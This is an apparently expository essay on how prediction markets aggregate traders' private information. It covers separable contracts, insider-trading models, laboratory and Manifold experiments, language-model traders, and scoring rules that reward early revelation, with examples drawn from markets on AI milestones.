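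When people hold complementary information, the order in which they speak can also affect what they conclude. *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (Kong, 2023) uses this idea to model pictures that look like a duck or a rabbit depending on which details the viewer combines first.

### Separable contracts

In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) worked out which contracts can get stuck like this. A contract is non-separable if, under some shared prior, every trader expects the same payout whatever her signal, even though the payout is still uncertain. Otherwise, it is separable.

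The compute-and-method contract is separable, so the traders can't all agree on the expected payout while the payout is uncertain. If there is any chance that Alice knows the compute is missing, she would expect zero in that case, so the traders can agree only if they all expect zero, which means the payout is certain to be zero. If there is no such chance, everyone knows that the lab has the compute, and Bob can work out the payout from his signal.

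Ostrovsky identifies two broad families of separable contracts. In the first, each signal is a number and the contract pays the number at a given rank, such as the lowest or the highest. The contract on compute and method is in this family, because it pays the lower of two numbers if we write 1 for an ingredient that is in place and 0 for one that is missing. In the second family, the payout rises with the sum of the signals. Conditionally independent evidence on a yes-or-no question works this way, because each piece shifts the logarithm of the odds by a fixed amount. The two noisy tests therefore make a separable contract if we treat the pooled forecast as the payout. So whether signals are substitutes or complements doesn't determine whether a contract is separable.

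Ostrovsky proved that in Hanson's market, the price of a separable contract converges to the pooled forecast in every Nash equilibrium, for any prior and any strictly proper scoring rule. For a non-separable contract, there is at least one prior and one equilibrium in which the price doesn't converge to that forecast.

The argument uses a hypothetical outsider who knows the traders' strategies and watches every trade. On average, her next belief equals her current one, so her beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while she was still unsure about the payout, separability would guarantee that at least one trader could expect to profit by moving the price, and that this profit wouldn't shrink to zero as trading continued. In equilibrium, no trader would leave such a profit untouched round after round, so the outsider must end up knowing the payout. The price must also match the payout,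 because otherwise even she could make money by correcting it.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of risk-neutral traders who share a prior, know the information structure and take turns without end. Ostrovsky fits infinitely many trades into a limited period by making the gaps between them shorter and shorter. The theorem also assumes that an equilibrium exists, which is still an open question for Hanson's original rule.

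Under these assumptions, the price gets arbitrarily close to the pooled forecast before trading ends, but the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. The price of a contract that closes on December 31 could be badly wrong until that afternoon. Ostrovsky cites a 2008 paper by Dimitrov and Sami, who found that with independent signals and no final round, no equilibrium is guaranteed to remove all uncertainty after any finite number of trades.

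A version of the theorem that includes uninformed traders also covers markets that could end after any round. A contract on a model's release is one example, because it ends early if the lab releases the model early. The price approaches the pooled forecast only if the market lasts long enough, and the lab may release the model before the price gets close.

Ostrovsky adds that the price of a non-separable contract still converges for almost every prior if traders don't randomize. But traders with mixed kinds of information often do best by randomizing, and he doesn't settle that case.

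### When agreement implies accuracy

Honest people who share a prior agree fairly quickly. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that the number of messages they need to agree approximately doesn't depend on how much they know. Kong and Schoenebeck give a short proof using entropy. If someone still has a signal worth more than ε bits after a round, the next round must reveal more than ε/2 bits on average. A yes-or-no question contains at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so this can't go on for more than 2/ε rounds.

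But the coin example shows that people can agree without being right. For conditionally independent signals, Kong and Schoenebeck prove that this can't happen. Their argument has three steps:

1. The signals remain conditionally independent after any history of announcements.
2. Such signals are substitutes, so together they are worth no more than the sum of what each is worth alone.
3. If none of the *n* traders has more than ε bits left to contribute, all of them together have at most *n*ε.

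For example, suppose the price is near 50% and two traders' own forecasts typically differ from it by about 1.9 percentage points. Each signal then carries about 0.001 bits of information, and the two together carry at most 0.002. The pooled forecast is therefore typically within about 2.6 points of the price.

Frongillo and colleagues prove a similar result for a broader class of signals, which they call rectangle substitutes. For Alice's and Bob's signals to qualify, learning Alice's exact signal must be no more useful to someone who knows Bob's exact signal than to someone who doesn't. This must hold whatever sets of possible values the two signals have already been narrowed down to.

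Their proof divides the scale from 0 to 100% into narrow bands. If Alice and Bob nearly agree, their forecasts usually fall in the same band, so Bob would learn little from hearing which band Alice's is in. Her forecast varies little within a band, whatever her exact signal. Because the signals are substitutes, learning her exact signal once he knew the band would change Bob's forecast even less on average. Bob's forecast must therefore already be close to the pooled forecast.

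The guarantee is too weak to be useful for estimating the error in a real market. Frongillo and colleagues measure disagreement by ε, a quarter of the average squared difference between the two forecasts, and prove that each forecast's average squared error is at most 10ε^(1/3). The error must therefore vanish as disagreement does, but to guarantee a typical error of no more than 10 percentage points, Alice and Bob would have to agree to within about 0.006 points. If the signals are imperfect substitutes, violating the condition by an average of δ, the limit on the squared error rises by only δ. Frongillo and colleagues also extend the main result to other measures of error, including the one that matches the logarithmic score.

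These theorems concern agreement between people's beliefs, which an observer can't infer from a steady price. When no one trades, the traders may agree, or they may be holding back, like Alice in the compute-and-method example.

### When the traders change

Whether a contract is separable depends on what each trader knows, and market designers rarely know that. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, give an example that we can adapt into a contract on when a model is released. The contract pays nothing if the release comes in the first quarter of the year, $1 in the second, $2 in the third and $3 in the fourth. The probability of release is 3/8 in each of the second and third quarters, and 1/8 in each of the first and fourth.

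One trader knows whether the release will come in an odd or even quarter. Another knows whether it will come in a middle quarter or an outer one. Together they know the exact quarter, but each expects a payout of $1.50 whatever she has learned, so the price stays at $1.50.

If the second trader is replaced with someone who knows which half of the year the release will fall in, the payout becomes the sum of two parts, one known to each trader, so the contract is separable. The contract and the prior are unchanged.

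Galanis and Mikhalishchev show that very few contracts are separable whoever trades. Apart from contracts that always pay the same amount, there are two kinds:

- contracts that pay one amount in a single state of the world and another amount in every other state;
- contracts that pay their highest amount in a single state, their lowest in another and a middle amount in all the rest.

Most yes-or-no questions about AI fit neither description, because both yes and no can come about in several ways.

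Research can break a deadlock. If a trader in the quarterly example buys even a noisy report on the release date, her forecast may move away from $1.50, and the other trader may then be able to work out the rest. In one calculation by Galanis and Mikhalishchev, nobody buys research when its unit cost is above 4.5, and the price stays wrong. Just below that cost, one trader buys some and the price reaches the right answer. An average of the traders' separate opinions would improve only gradually as research got cheaper.

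If a contract pays a different amount in every state, its price never stays stuck when research is cheap enough. But if there are at least two ways for the contract to end in yes and at least two for it to end in no, then for some distributions of knowledge and some priors, the price can stay stuck unless research is free. When research is very cheap, this can happen only if the price is already close to 0 or 100%, where a trader has little to gain from learning more. Such a price is usually nearly right but occasionally completely wrong.

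### When traders can't name a single probability

The theory also assumes that each trader can express her beliefs as exact probabilities. An ambiguity-averse trader instead considers a range of probabilities and judges each trade by the one least favorable to it.

Suppose Alice would put the chance of a milestone between 20% and 50% after good news, and between 10% and 35% after bad news. If the price is 30%, any trade would lose money on average under some probability she considers reasonable, so she leaves the price alone in both cases and nobody learns her news. If the price had opened at 5%, she would have raised it to 20% after good news and to 10% after bad news, and the other traders could have told which news she had.

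Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019), in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, show that this can keep the price of even a separable contract from reaching the right value. In their example, a contract pays $1 if Britain votes to leave the European Union. One trader knows whether the referendum will go ahead, and the other knows whether the result will be a vote to remain. If both start from a single prior and leave is going to win, honest trading soon brings the price to $1. But suppose they have several priors, at least one of which gives a leave vote no chance, and the market opens at zero. Neither trader then moves the price, although their combined information implies that it should be $1. If the same market had opened at $1, it would have ended at the right price.

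The failure can happen even if no prior rules out the truth, and however narrow the range of priors is. Galanis and colleagues define a stricter class of "strongly separable" contracts that avoid it at any opening price. In the referendum example, one such contract pays $3 for leave, $2 for remain and $1 for a cancelled vote. However, no contract is strongly separable for every information structure.

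They were partly prompted by a real market on the referendum, which gave leave only a 20% chance when it closed. One such miss is weak evidence, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But their argument applies best to events with few precedents, such as the arrival of AGI.

### How uninformed traders give an insider cover

Hanson's market uses a sponsor's money to attract informed traders. A market without a sponsor can still attract them if they can profit from people who trade for reasons unrelated to the contract's value. In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985), Albert Kyle modeled how fast information reaches the price in such a market.

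One insider knows exactly what a contract will pay, while uninformed traders buy and sell at random. Dealers see only the total of everyone's orders and set the price at the payout they expect given that total. A large net purchase could mean that the insider has good news or that many uninformed traders happened to buy, so the dealers raise the price by less than they would if they knew the insider was buying.

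Kyle assumes that the payout follows a bell curve, as it might for a contract that pays $1 for each month until a release. If trading is continuous and *t* is the fraction of the trading period that has passed, then

variance remaining at time *t* = (1 − *t*) × variance at the start.

Halfway through, the dealers have removed half of their initial uncertainty, measured by variance. The price reaches the true value only at the end.

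The insider trades gradually because the dealers' response to orders depends on when they expect her to trade. If they expected her to trade heavily at the start, early orders would move the price sharply and later ones only slightly, so she would do better to wait. If they expected her to wait, early orders would have little effect on the price, and she would do better to trade at once. In equilibrium, the price is equally sensitive to orders throughout, and she reveals her information at a steady rate.

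More uninformed trading doesn't slow the price's approach to the truth. Suppose the payout has a standard deviation of $5 and the uninformed traders' net orders over the whole period have a standard deviation of 1,000 contracts. Each contract bought then raises the price by half a cent, and the insider expects to make $5,000. If uninformed trading doubles, each contract raises the price by only a quarter of a cent. The insider trades twice as much, so the pace stays the same, and she expects to make $10,000.

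Kyle's model disagrees most clearly with the account based on substitutes and complements when there is only one insider. She has no other informed traders to wait for or race against. Ostrovsky points out that she would reveal everything in her first trade in Hanson's market, but in Kyle's she takes the whole trading period to do so.

An insider may also tell other traders her news. In *Revealing information*, Allmis, Pin and Vega Redondo (2026) study a market based on Kyle's in which everyone knows how the small, uninformed traders will behave, so the price would reveal the insider's news if she kept it to herself. They find that she sometimes shares her news with other large traders when it is neither very good nor very bad, because this reduces the competition she faces from them. Outsiders then can't be sure whether a price reflects one trader's news or several traders' shared news,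 so they can't always work out what the news was. Trading happens only once in this model, so it doesn't address how quickly prices reveal news.

### Insiders who compete

Craig Holden and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam added more insiders in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (1992). When two or more insiders know the same thing, each tries to trade before the others use up the profit. As trading rounds become more frequent, almost all the information reaches the price almost immediately. This result agrees with the account based on substitutes.

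Douglas Foster and S. Viswanathan gave the insiders different but related information in *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others* (1996). Their traders compete hard at first and then slow down. Kerry Back, Henry Cao and Gregory Willard solved a continuous version in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders* (2000). For two insiders whose signals together reveal the payout and have a correlation of ρ at the start, the share of the variance remaining at time *t* works out to

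1 / [1 + ((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) × ln(1/(1 − *t*))].

The table compares them with a lone insider who has both signals.

| Share of trading period passed | Lone insider | Two insiders, correlation 0 | Two insiders, correlation 0.5 | Two insiders, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% left | 90.5% | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 59.1% | 32.5% | 7.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 30.3% | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 1% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 1.1% |

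Most of the information comes out early when the insiders' signals overlap heavily, but when the signals are unrelated, almost a fifth of the variance remains with 1% of the time left. Back, Cao and Willard prove that, from some date onward, the price reflects less information than it would with a single insider. With a correlation of 0.5, that date comes about 85% of the way through the period.

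The slowdown happens because dealers see only the insiders' combined orders, from which they gradually learn the sum of the two signals. Once they know the sum fairly well, a high signal for Alice implies a low one for Bob. She then thinks the price is too low, while he probably thinks it is too high. Each would like the other to trade first and push the price the wrong way, which would make their own trade more profitable. In the example where the signals start with a correlation of 0.5, their correlation given what the dealers know turns negative when 49% of the trading period has passed.

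This fits the classification of signals about parts of a sum, where two signals are substitutes under squared error if their correlation is positive and complements if it is negative. In these terms, the insiders compete hard while their signals are substitutes and hold back once the signals become complements. This is only an analogy, because squared error doesn't determine what traders earn in these models.

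The pace also differs from that in Hanson's market. In Kyle's market, insiders with different signals trade gradually, whether those signals are substitutes or complements, because uninformed orders hide some of their trading. In Hanson's market, everyone can also see each trader's move separately. If Alice reveals part of a signal that is positively correlated with Bob's, the rest of her signal is still positively correlated with his. The mixing of orders in Kyle's market makes the correlation negative. Two insiders who would trade quickly if others could see their trades separately may therefore wait for each other when they trade anonymously.

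## Measuring when information arrives, and what experiments found

The theory predicts that an outsider can't foresee which way the price will move, whether traders hurry or wait. Waiting changes when the price moves. A single price chart therefore can't show that traders are waiting, but the pattern of movement across many markets can.

### Why waiting causes no drift

In equilibrium, the price after each trade is the best forecast given everything that trades have revealed. If Alice keeps quiet about the compute, the price stays at 25%, and the lab reaches its milestone in 25% of such cases. If anyone watching could tell that the price would rise to 30% on average by next month, they would buy at 25 cents, expecting to make 5 cents, and push the price to 30 cents today. Alice can profit from waiting only because nobody else knows which way her news will move the price.

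If someone looks back only at milestones that labs have reached, prices will seem to have drifted upward, however well the markets worked. The price has to rise to 100% in all of those markets, so earlier prices will look too low. In the compute-and-method example, the price goes from 25% to 50% to 100% every time the lab reaches its milestone.

The price of a contract with a deadline also tends to fall while nothing happens. If a lab has a 10% chance of releasing a model next month and, failing that, a 10% chance the month after, a contract on a release within two months should trade at 19%. After a month without a release, it should fall to 10%. This happens nine times out of ten, but the price jumps to 100% the other time, so the average is still 19%.

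If prices still drift predictably after allowing for these effects, strategic waiting isn't the explanation. Perhaps few people are paying attention, those paying attention have run out of money, or trading fees exceed the profit from correcting the price.

### How much of the movement comes late

The absence of drift leads to a useful identity. If *p*₀ is the opening price and *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ are the prices after each trade, then

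E[(*p*₁ − *p*₀)²] + E[(*p*₂ − *p*₁)²] + … + E[(*p*ₙ − *p*ₙ₋₁)²] = Var(*p*ₙ).

This is because the total change in price is the sum of the separate changes, and squaring that sum gives the square of each change plus products of pairs of changes. Whatever the earlier change in a pair was, the later one averages zero, so the products average zero too, leaving only the squares.

The total therefore doesn't depend on when traders reveal their information. With compute and method, the final price is 100% a quarter of the time and 0% otherwise, so its variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The table shows how Alice's choice divides the total movement between trades, both in this example and with the noisy tests.

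| Expected squared change in price | Compute and method: Alice speaks first | Compute and method: Alice waits | Noisy tests: Alice speaks first | Noisy tests: Alice waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's first trade | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0 |
| Bob's trade | 0.1250 | 0.0625 | 0.0424 | 0.0900 |
| Alice's last trade | 0 | 0.1250 | 0 | 0.0424 |
| Total | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1324 | 0.1324 |

In the compute-and-method case, Alice does best by waiting, and two thirds of the price movement then comes at her last trade. None of it would come at that trade if she revealed her information first. In the noisy-tests case, she does best by revealing her information first, and 68% of the movement comes immediately.

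An analyst could apply this to real markets by taking many similar contracts, adding up the squared daily price changes, and working out what share came before a given date. If the analyst includes the final jump to 0 or 100% at settlement, the total for a contract that opens at *p* should average *p*(1 − *p*). A higher average would mean prices were also moving for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For example, if a mistaken trade moves the price by 5 points and someone later reverses it, the two moves add 0.005 to the total without changing the final price.

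But a large share of late movement doesn't prove that anyone was holding back, because the information itself may have arrived late. If a lab runs its decisive safety test in December, the price should move in December. To measure delay, the analyst has to know when traders learned what they know, which is rarely possible on a real exchange. In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter hands out the information and so knows exactly when each trader received it.

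### Trading in a fixed order

Jian and Sami (2012) tested the theory most directly, in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. They ran laboratory markets with Hanson's scoring rule and varied how information was distributed among the participants and whether people traded in a fixed sequence or whenever they liked. They also compared reporting probabilities directly with buying and selling contracts, and found no significant difference in performance.

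When the order was fixed, the main predictions about timing held. Prices reflected complementary information more slowly, and traders with complementary information delayed more of their trades. The theory of the time also predicted that these traders would bluff more, but they didn't. That prediction now looks like the weakest part of the theory, because Gao and colleagues later found that when signals are independent, Alice has a reason to stay silent but none to bluff.

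When people could trade freely, the predictions failed. Markets with a fixed order were also more accurate overall.

One plausible reason for the failure is that the proofs work backwards from a trade that everyone knows to be the last, and free trading has no such trade. Another is that traders find it harder to interpret what others do. If Bob knows that it is Alice's turn and she leaves the price alone, he can try to work out why. If she can trade at any time, she may just be waiting or slow.

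*Learning from unrealized versus realized prices* describes an experiment in which participants traded an asset either simultaneously or one after another. Its results suggest that prices adjust slowly partly because people struggle to work out what they could infer from a price they have not yet seen. Trading one after another makes this easier, because each trader sees the result of the previous trade before making her own.

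Strategic waiting requires still more reasoning, since Alice has to predict what Bob will infer from her silence. The economist Terri Kneeland estimated that 93% of experimental subjects act rationally, but only 44% reason at least three levels deep, where each level adds another person's beliefs about someone else's rationality. Only 22% reach a fourth level.

This limits what we can learn from the experiment about AI timeline markets. Traders on Kalshi don't take turns, so these markets are closer to the version of the experiment in which the predictions failed. The result shows that people can wait when their information is complementary, but not that they usually do so on an exchange.

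### How much information the price takes in

Prices in laboratory markets often leave out much of traders' private information, even at the end of trading. Page and Siemroth (2021) studied 664 experimental markets from five earlier studies. They found that prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of what traders privately knew, according to the summary in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026). Strategic waiting alone can't explain this, because in that theory everyone reports honestly at their last opportunity.

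The type of contract matters too. In *Security Design and Information Aggregation in Markets*, Chen and Kwasnica ran 11 sessions with five students in each. Each student received an independent clue, equally likely to be "G" or "B". In five sessions, the contract paid 150 experimental dollars if most of the clues were G and 50 otherwise. In the other six, it paid 150 if the number of G clues was odd and 50 otherwise, a five-person version of the exclusive-or puzzle.

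The students submitted bids in rounds, and the price was the average bid. If they had all bid honestly, the first price in the majority market would have revealed the number of G clues, and the second price would have been correct. In the odd-number market, every honest bid would have been 100, and the price would have stayed there.

| | Majority contract | Odd-number contract |
|---|---|---|
| First price within 25 dollars of the payout | 15% of markets | 8% |
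| Last price within 25 dollars of the payout | 42.5% | 10.4% |
| Average error over all rounds, in dollars | 41 | 52 |

As expected, the majority contract did better, but its price was still far from the true value in most markets. A price that reflected none of the clues would have been off by 50 dollars, so an average error of 41 dollars is a modest improvement. In the majority markets, only 13 of the 200 opening bids were close to the honest value. Most students adjusted their bids towards the previous price, even in the odd-number markets, where honest prices would have contained no useful information.

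The clues were independent in both kinds of market, so the difference has more to do with whether a contract is separable than with whether signals are substitutes or complements. But when Galanis and colleagues tested their theory of ambiguity with human traders, they found, as they had predicted, that prices of separable contracts could still miss the pooled forecast and that the opening price affected the result.

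### When several people share each clue

Other experiments have had more success with complementary information. In a design that Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder introduced in 1988, the truth is one of three states, X, Y or Z. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* explains that each half of the traders learns that a different false state is impossible, so if the truth is Z, half know that it isn't X and half know that it isn't Y. The first clue removes 0.585 bits of uncertainty and the second removes 1 bit, so the clues are complements under the logarithmic score.

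In *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets* (2025), Choo, Kaplan and Zhou made this harder by putting the two halves in separate markets. Traders with one clue couldn't see prices in the other market. The only link was a group of intermediaries who had no clues but could trade in both. The experiment involved 216 students in Shanghai, and each market was open for three minutes per round.

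Once traders had some experience, prices in both markets approached the correct values, and the speed didn't differ systematically between the versions with two and six intermediaries. Competition mainly affected who made money. Intermediaries earned more than the informed traders when there were two intermediaries, and about as much when there were six.

This success is consistent with the theory that complements cause delay, because four traders held each clue and none of them could save it for later without risking that another would use it first. An AI company where a whole team knows that a training run has finished is more like this experiment than like the game between Alice and Bob. According to the theory, an engineer has more reason to delay trading if only she knows.

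### Random trades on Manifold

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what traders have learned, but they can make a trade based on no information and measure how long other traders take to correct the price. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) did this in 817 markets on Manifold, where people bet with a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations. Many of the questions were about AI and how fast it would develop.

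They chose at random whether to raise each price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 or leave it alone. Immediately after the trades, the average gap between the raised and lowered prices was about 10 points.

| Time since the trade | Remaining gap, in percentage points | Share of the gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days, all markets | 5.6 | 44% |
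| 60 days, markets still open | 5.9 | 41% |

Busier markets recovered faster. After a week, the gap had closed by 33% in markets with more traders than the median and by 17% in those with fewer. It had closed by 47% in markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus and by 23% in the others. Metaculus gave traders another estimate to check the price against. The Metaculus result is less certain because only about 9% of the markets had a matching question.

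Slow correction is only part of the explanation. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders disagree about the probability and don't want to risk too much money. In a simulation with 11 such traders, a 5-point push reversed by only about 40%, even after everyone had had plenty of time to respond. If traders adopted the new price as their own belief, the push didn't reverse at all. The effect of a random trade on the price can therefore last until real news arrives.

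The recovery would also be hard for other traders to exploit. Rasooly and Rozzi could predict it because they knew their trades were random, but other traders had to consider that the buyer might know something they didn't.

Real money didn't make an obvious difference. In a follow-up with 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by 4 points. Among markets with trading in the previous day, the gap closed by 43%, compared with 51% in similar markets from the main experiment.

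Rasooly and Rozzi excluded questions that would resolve after 2025 because they considered them less representative of the markets on other platforms. They acknowledged that very long-run markets may be relatively easy to manipulate, so prices of contracts on AGI in the 2030s could recover more slowly than these figures suggest. If a thinly traded market takes months to correct a meaningless trade, it may also respond slowly to real information, even if nobody is strategically withholding that information.

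### Language models as traders

AI agents now trade too. According to Galanis, the brokerage Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own agents to their accounts. Galanis tested how well such agents combine private information by running 4,076 markets, each with three language models trading under the logarithmic version of Hanson's rule.

The models received answers to three yes-or-no questions, such as whether sales in a certain country would exceed a million. Each answer was equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others. The market's question was whether the company's profits would exceed a million, which depended on those answers. The models took turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds.

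The table shows how often the final price was within 10 points of the truth. The January column covers the four most capable teams in the first set of markets. The April column covers teams of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were frontier models at the time.

| The market resolves to yes if | What the models know | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two answers are yes | One answer each, all yes | 66.0% | 80.6% |
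| All three are yes | One answer each, the third trader's is no | 86.8% | 100% |
| All three are yes | One answer each, all yes | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Exactly two are yes | Two answers each, all yes | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The second and third rows use the same rule as the compute-and-method example, with a third ingredient added. The perfect score in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because the third trader knew from her own answer that the market would resolve to no. In the third row, a trader had to infer the other two answers from the price, and even the April models did so only about half the time.

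In the last row, a trader has to learn from the others not moving the price. Better models didn't solve this problem more often, but they made fewer confident mistakes. Two thirds of the April markets ended close to 50%.

In the first three rows, the signals are independent, so they are complements under this scoring rule. With six or nine rounds, the second and third traders should therefore reveal nothing until after the first trader's last trade. The models didn't behave this way. In the first two kinds of market, the more capable teams' prices closely followed the path that honest reporting at the first opportunity would produce. Telling the models to maximize their profits over all rounds, rather than only the current one, had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the final price.

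Waiting could have been valuable. If everyone had reported honestly and immediately, the third trader would have earned £52 on average, compared with £9 for the first and £14 for the second. In practice, the first two lost money and the third made a profit.

The models did withhold information in their public comments, but with little planning. They revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when a market could end, even when they knew the market would last nine rounds. The first and second traders didn't become much more open at their own last opportunities, when they had nothing left to gain by withholding information.

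Extra rounds didn't make the final prices significantly more accurate either. This suggests that the models' main problem was inferring other traders' information, rather than waiting too long to reveal their own.

The choice of examples can also make weak traders look better than they are, because each row of the table used a single combination of answers. In the less capable teams, prices ended near 75% in both of the last two kinds of market, although the right price was 100% in one and 0% in the other. These teams' apparent success in the third row may reflect a habit of buying.

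*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) used a design closer to the noisy tests. It gave ten GPT-5.2 agents separate samples of random successes and failures and let them trade with each other. In early trials, agents told to be cautious rarely traded, preferring to put their money elsewhere. What such agents know doesn't get into the price, whether it is a substitute or a complement.

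Experiments with language-model traders don't show how people would trade. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) used language models to repeat a classic experiment in which human buyers and sellers reliably settle on the competitive price. The models' markets never fully settled on it, and their prices were more scattered in every round than prices in human markets.

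## Market rules that bring information out sooner

Whether traders act early or wait depends on what each choice would earn them, and the market's sponsor has some control over that. The sponsor can change the scoring rule, penalize late trades, split the question into smaller ones, or pay traders more the longer their information has been in the price.

### Changing the shape of the scoring rule

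News is worth most where the function *G* bends sharply, so Chen and Waggoner suggest a *G* that bends sharply near the opening price and flattens out further away. The first piece of news then earns more than later pieces, so more signals become substitutes.

In the compute-and-method example, the market opens at 25%, but the logarithmic score's *G* is lowest at 50%, which is where good news about the compute moves the price. A different rule could pay as if each forecaster could buy or sell one $1 contract at 25 cents. Its *G* is V-shaped and lowest at 25%. Under this rule, Alice's signal is worth 25 cents to someone who knows nothing else. If the news is bad, she sells a worthless contract for 25 cents, and if it is good, she pays 25 cents for a contract worth 50 cents. Bob's signal then adds only 12.5 cents on average, so the two signals are now substitutes.

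Anunrojwong shows how to find such rules with a linear program. The unknowns are the heights of *G* at each probability the signals could lead to. These heights must satisfy three sets of linear conditions: the signals must be substitutes, *G* must be U-shaped, and the rule must not pay everyone the same whatever they report. In our example, we can set *G* to 0 at 0% and 100%, and to −1 at 25%. The signals are substitutes if *G* at 50% is at least −1, and the U shape requires it to be at most −2/3, so any height in between works.

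The thesis proves that a suitable rule exists whenever an outcome requires several independent ingredients, however many there are. No rule works for the exclusive-or of two fair coin flips, which are complements under every rule. Many other questions also have no solution. Anunrojwong considers five independent facts, each true with probability 1/3, and every yes-or-no question that depends only on how many of them are true. There are 64 such questions, and the thesis lists only 10 for which a rule exists. (The list leaves out the question of whether all five are true, which the thesis's own proof covers, and its opposite, so the correct number is at least 12.)

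The designer also has to know the information structure, including how likely each signal is. Another difficulty is that the program guarantees only weak substitutes, while Chen and Waggoner's theorem on immediate revelation requires strong ones. Under the V-shaped rule, for example, Alice no longer wants to stay silent, but she still gains by hiding some of what she knows. She expects 25 cents if she reveals everything at her first trade, and can expect about 29 cents if she hides good news one time in three by trading as if it might be bad.

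The V shape also gives forecasters little reason to be precise. Someone who thinks the probability is 60% expects to earn just as much by reporting 90%, since she would buy the contract either way. The sponsor can fix this by mixing in a little of the quadratic score, but the reward for precision will still be small.

### Discounts and surprise closings

Dimitrov and Sami proposed multiplying the profit or loss from each trade by a factor that shrinks as the market goes on. If Alice's last trade counts for a fraction *δ* of its usual value, then in the compute and method example, waiting earns her more than full honesty only when *δ* is above 0.311/0.500, or about 62%.

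An unpredictable closing time and the risk that Alice's news will leak both work the same way. She should prefer waiting over full honesty only if she has more than a 62% chance of still being able to profit by trading after Bob.

She can also reveal part of her signal by always raising the price on good news and sometimes raising it on bad news. The table shows how much each plan earns her if Bob knows which one she is using.

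| Chance that Alice can trade after Bob | Reveals everything, in bits | Reveals nothing, in bits | Best plan, in bits | How often the best plan raises the price on bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.311 | 0.250 | 0.325 | 10% |
| 62% | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.345 | 23% |
| 75% | 0.311 | 0.375 | 0.381 | 54% |
| 90% | 0.311 | 0.450 | 0.450 | She leaves the price alone |

Under the logarithmic score, Alice stays completely silent only if her chance of a last trade is above about 83%. She reveals more as that chance falls, but she is never perfectly honest unless it is zero, because a bluff that Bob fully trusted could earn her an unlimited amount, as in the coin game. Under the quadratic score, which limits that gain, she reveals everything if the chance is below 50% and nothing if it is above.

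A contract on the date of a milestone has an uncertain closing time, because it closes when the milestone arrives. Suppose Alice faces the same payoffs, expects Bob to trade in three months, and thinks the milestone has a 15% chance of arriving in any given month. She has a 61% chance of being able to trade after him, so full honesty is slightly better than silence. If she expects him to trade within a week, the chance rises to 96%, so she waits. Uncertain closing times therefore discourage long waits much more than short ones.

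Early closing affects good and bad news differently. A contract on whether a lab will release a model by December closes early only if the lab releases it. Someone who knows that the release is close may lose her chance to trade, while someone who knows of a serious delay can trade until December.

### How steep a discount has to be

Dimitrov and Sami showed that when two traders with independent signals take turns indefinitely, discounting makes the expected gap between the price and the pooled forecast shrink exponentially with the number of trades. But traders may still bluff along the way.

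Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, proposes a different discount that aims to make traders both honest and prompt. Each forecast's score gets a weight *k* that depends on when the trader posted it. A trader who replaces *p* with *q* receives

*k*(now) × *S*(*q*, outcome) − *k*(when *p* was posted) × *S*(*p*, outcome).

The scores of intermediate forecasts still cancel, as under Hanson's rule, so the sponsor's expected loss is limited and an automated market maker can run the market.

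Ban calculates the discount needed when two people estimate a quantity, such as a date, with normally distributed errors. If both are equally accurate, have no useful prior and are scored with the logarithmic rule, they need no discount unless the correlation between their errors is below −0.5. At a correlation of −0.9, Alice's first forecast must count five times as much as her second, and at −0.99, fifty times as much. At −1, no discount is enough.

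Without a discount, Alice always has a reason to lie at her first trade in these examples under the quadratic score. The score limits how much she can lose on a very wrong forecast, so a big lie can be profitable even when a small one isn't. Ban proves that a steep enough discount removes this incentive too, except when the errors are perfectly correlated.

Discounting later forecasts lets someone with no information profit by repeating the current price. If the price is 50% and the weight has fallen from 1 to 0.5, repeating it earns half a point under the logarithmic score. A steep discount also leaves little reward for trading on later news. If each trade reduces the weight by 10%, the fifty-first forecast counts for about 0.5% as much as the first, which would be a serious problem for a market on AGI that stays open for ten years.

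Ban suggests basing the discount on the number of trades rather than the date, so that it is steepest just after big news, when many people are trading. The sponsor could also reset the weight at unannounced times, because traders who knew when a reset was coming might wait for it.

Ban considers two other rules that encourage traders to be honest but not to trade early. One pays everybody the score of the final forecast, so nobody gains by misleading anyone. But people can reveal their information as late as they like, and someone who contributes nothing earns as much as everyone else. The other scores every trade but pays each trader only her lowest score, so she does best to trade once. She may wait for the most profitable moment to make that trade, and she won't reveal anything she learns afterwards.

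### Scoring a forecast for every day it stands

Metaculus handles lateness differently, by giving forecasters a score of zero for the time before their first forecast. According to its *Scores FAQ*, a forecast earns a score for every moment it stands, and the final score is the average over the question's planned lifetime. In the site's example, someone joins a five-day question on the second day and scores −32, +49, +49 and +68 on the remaining days. Her final score is the sum divided by five, or +27.

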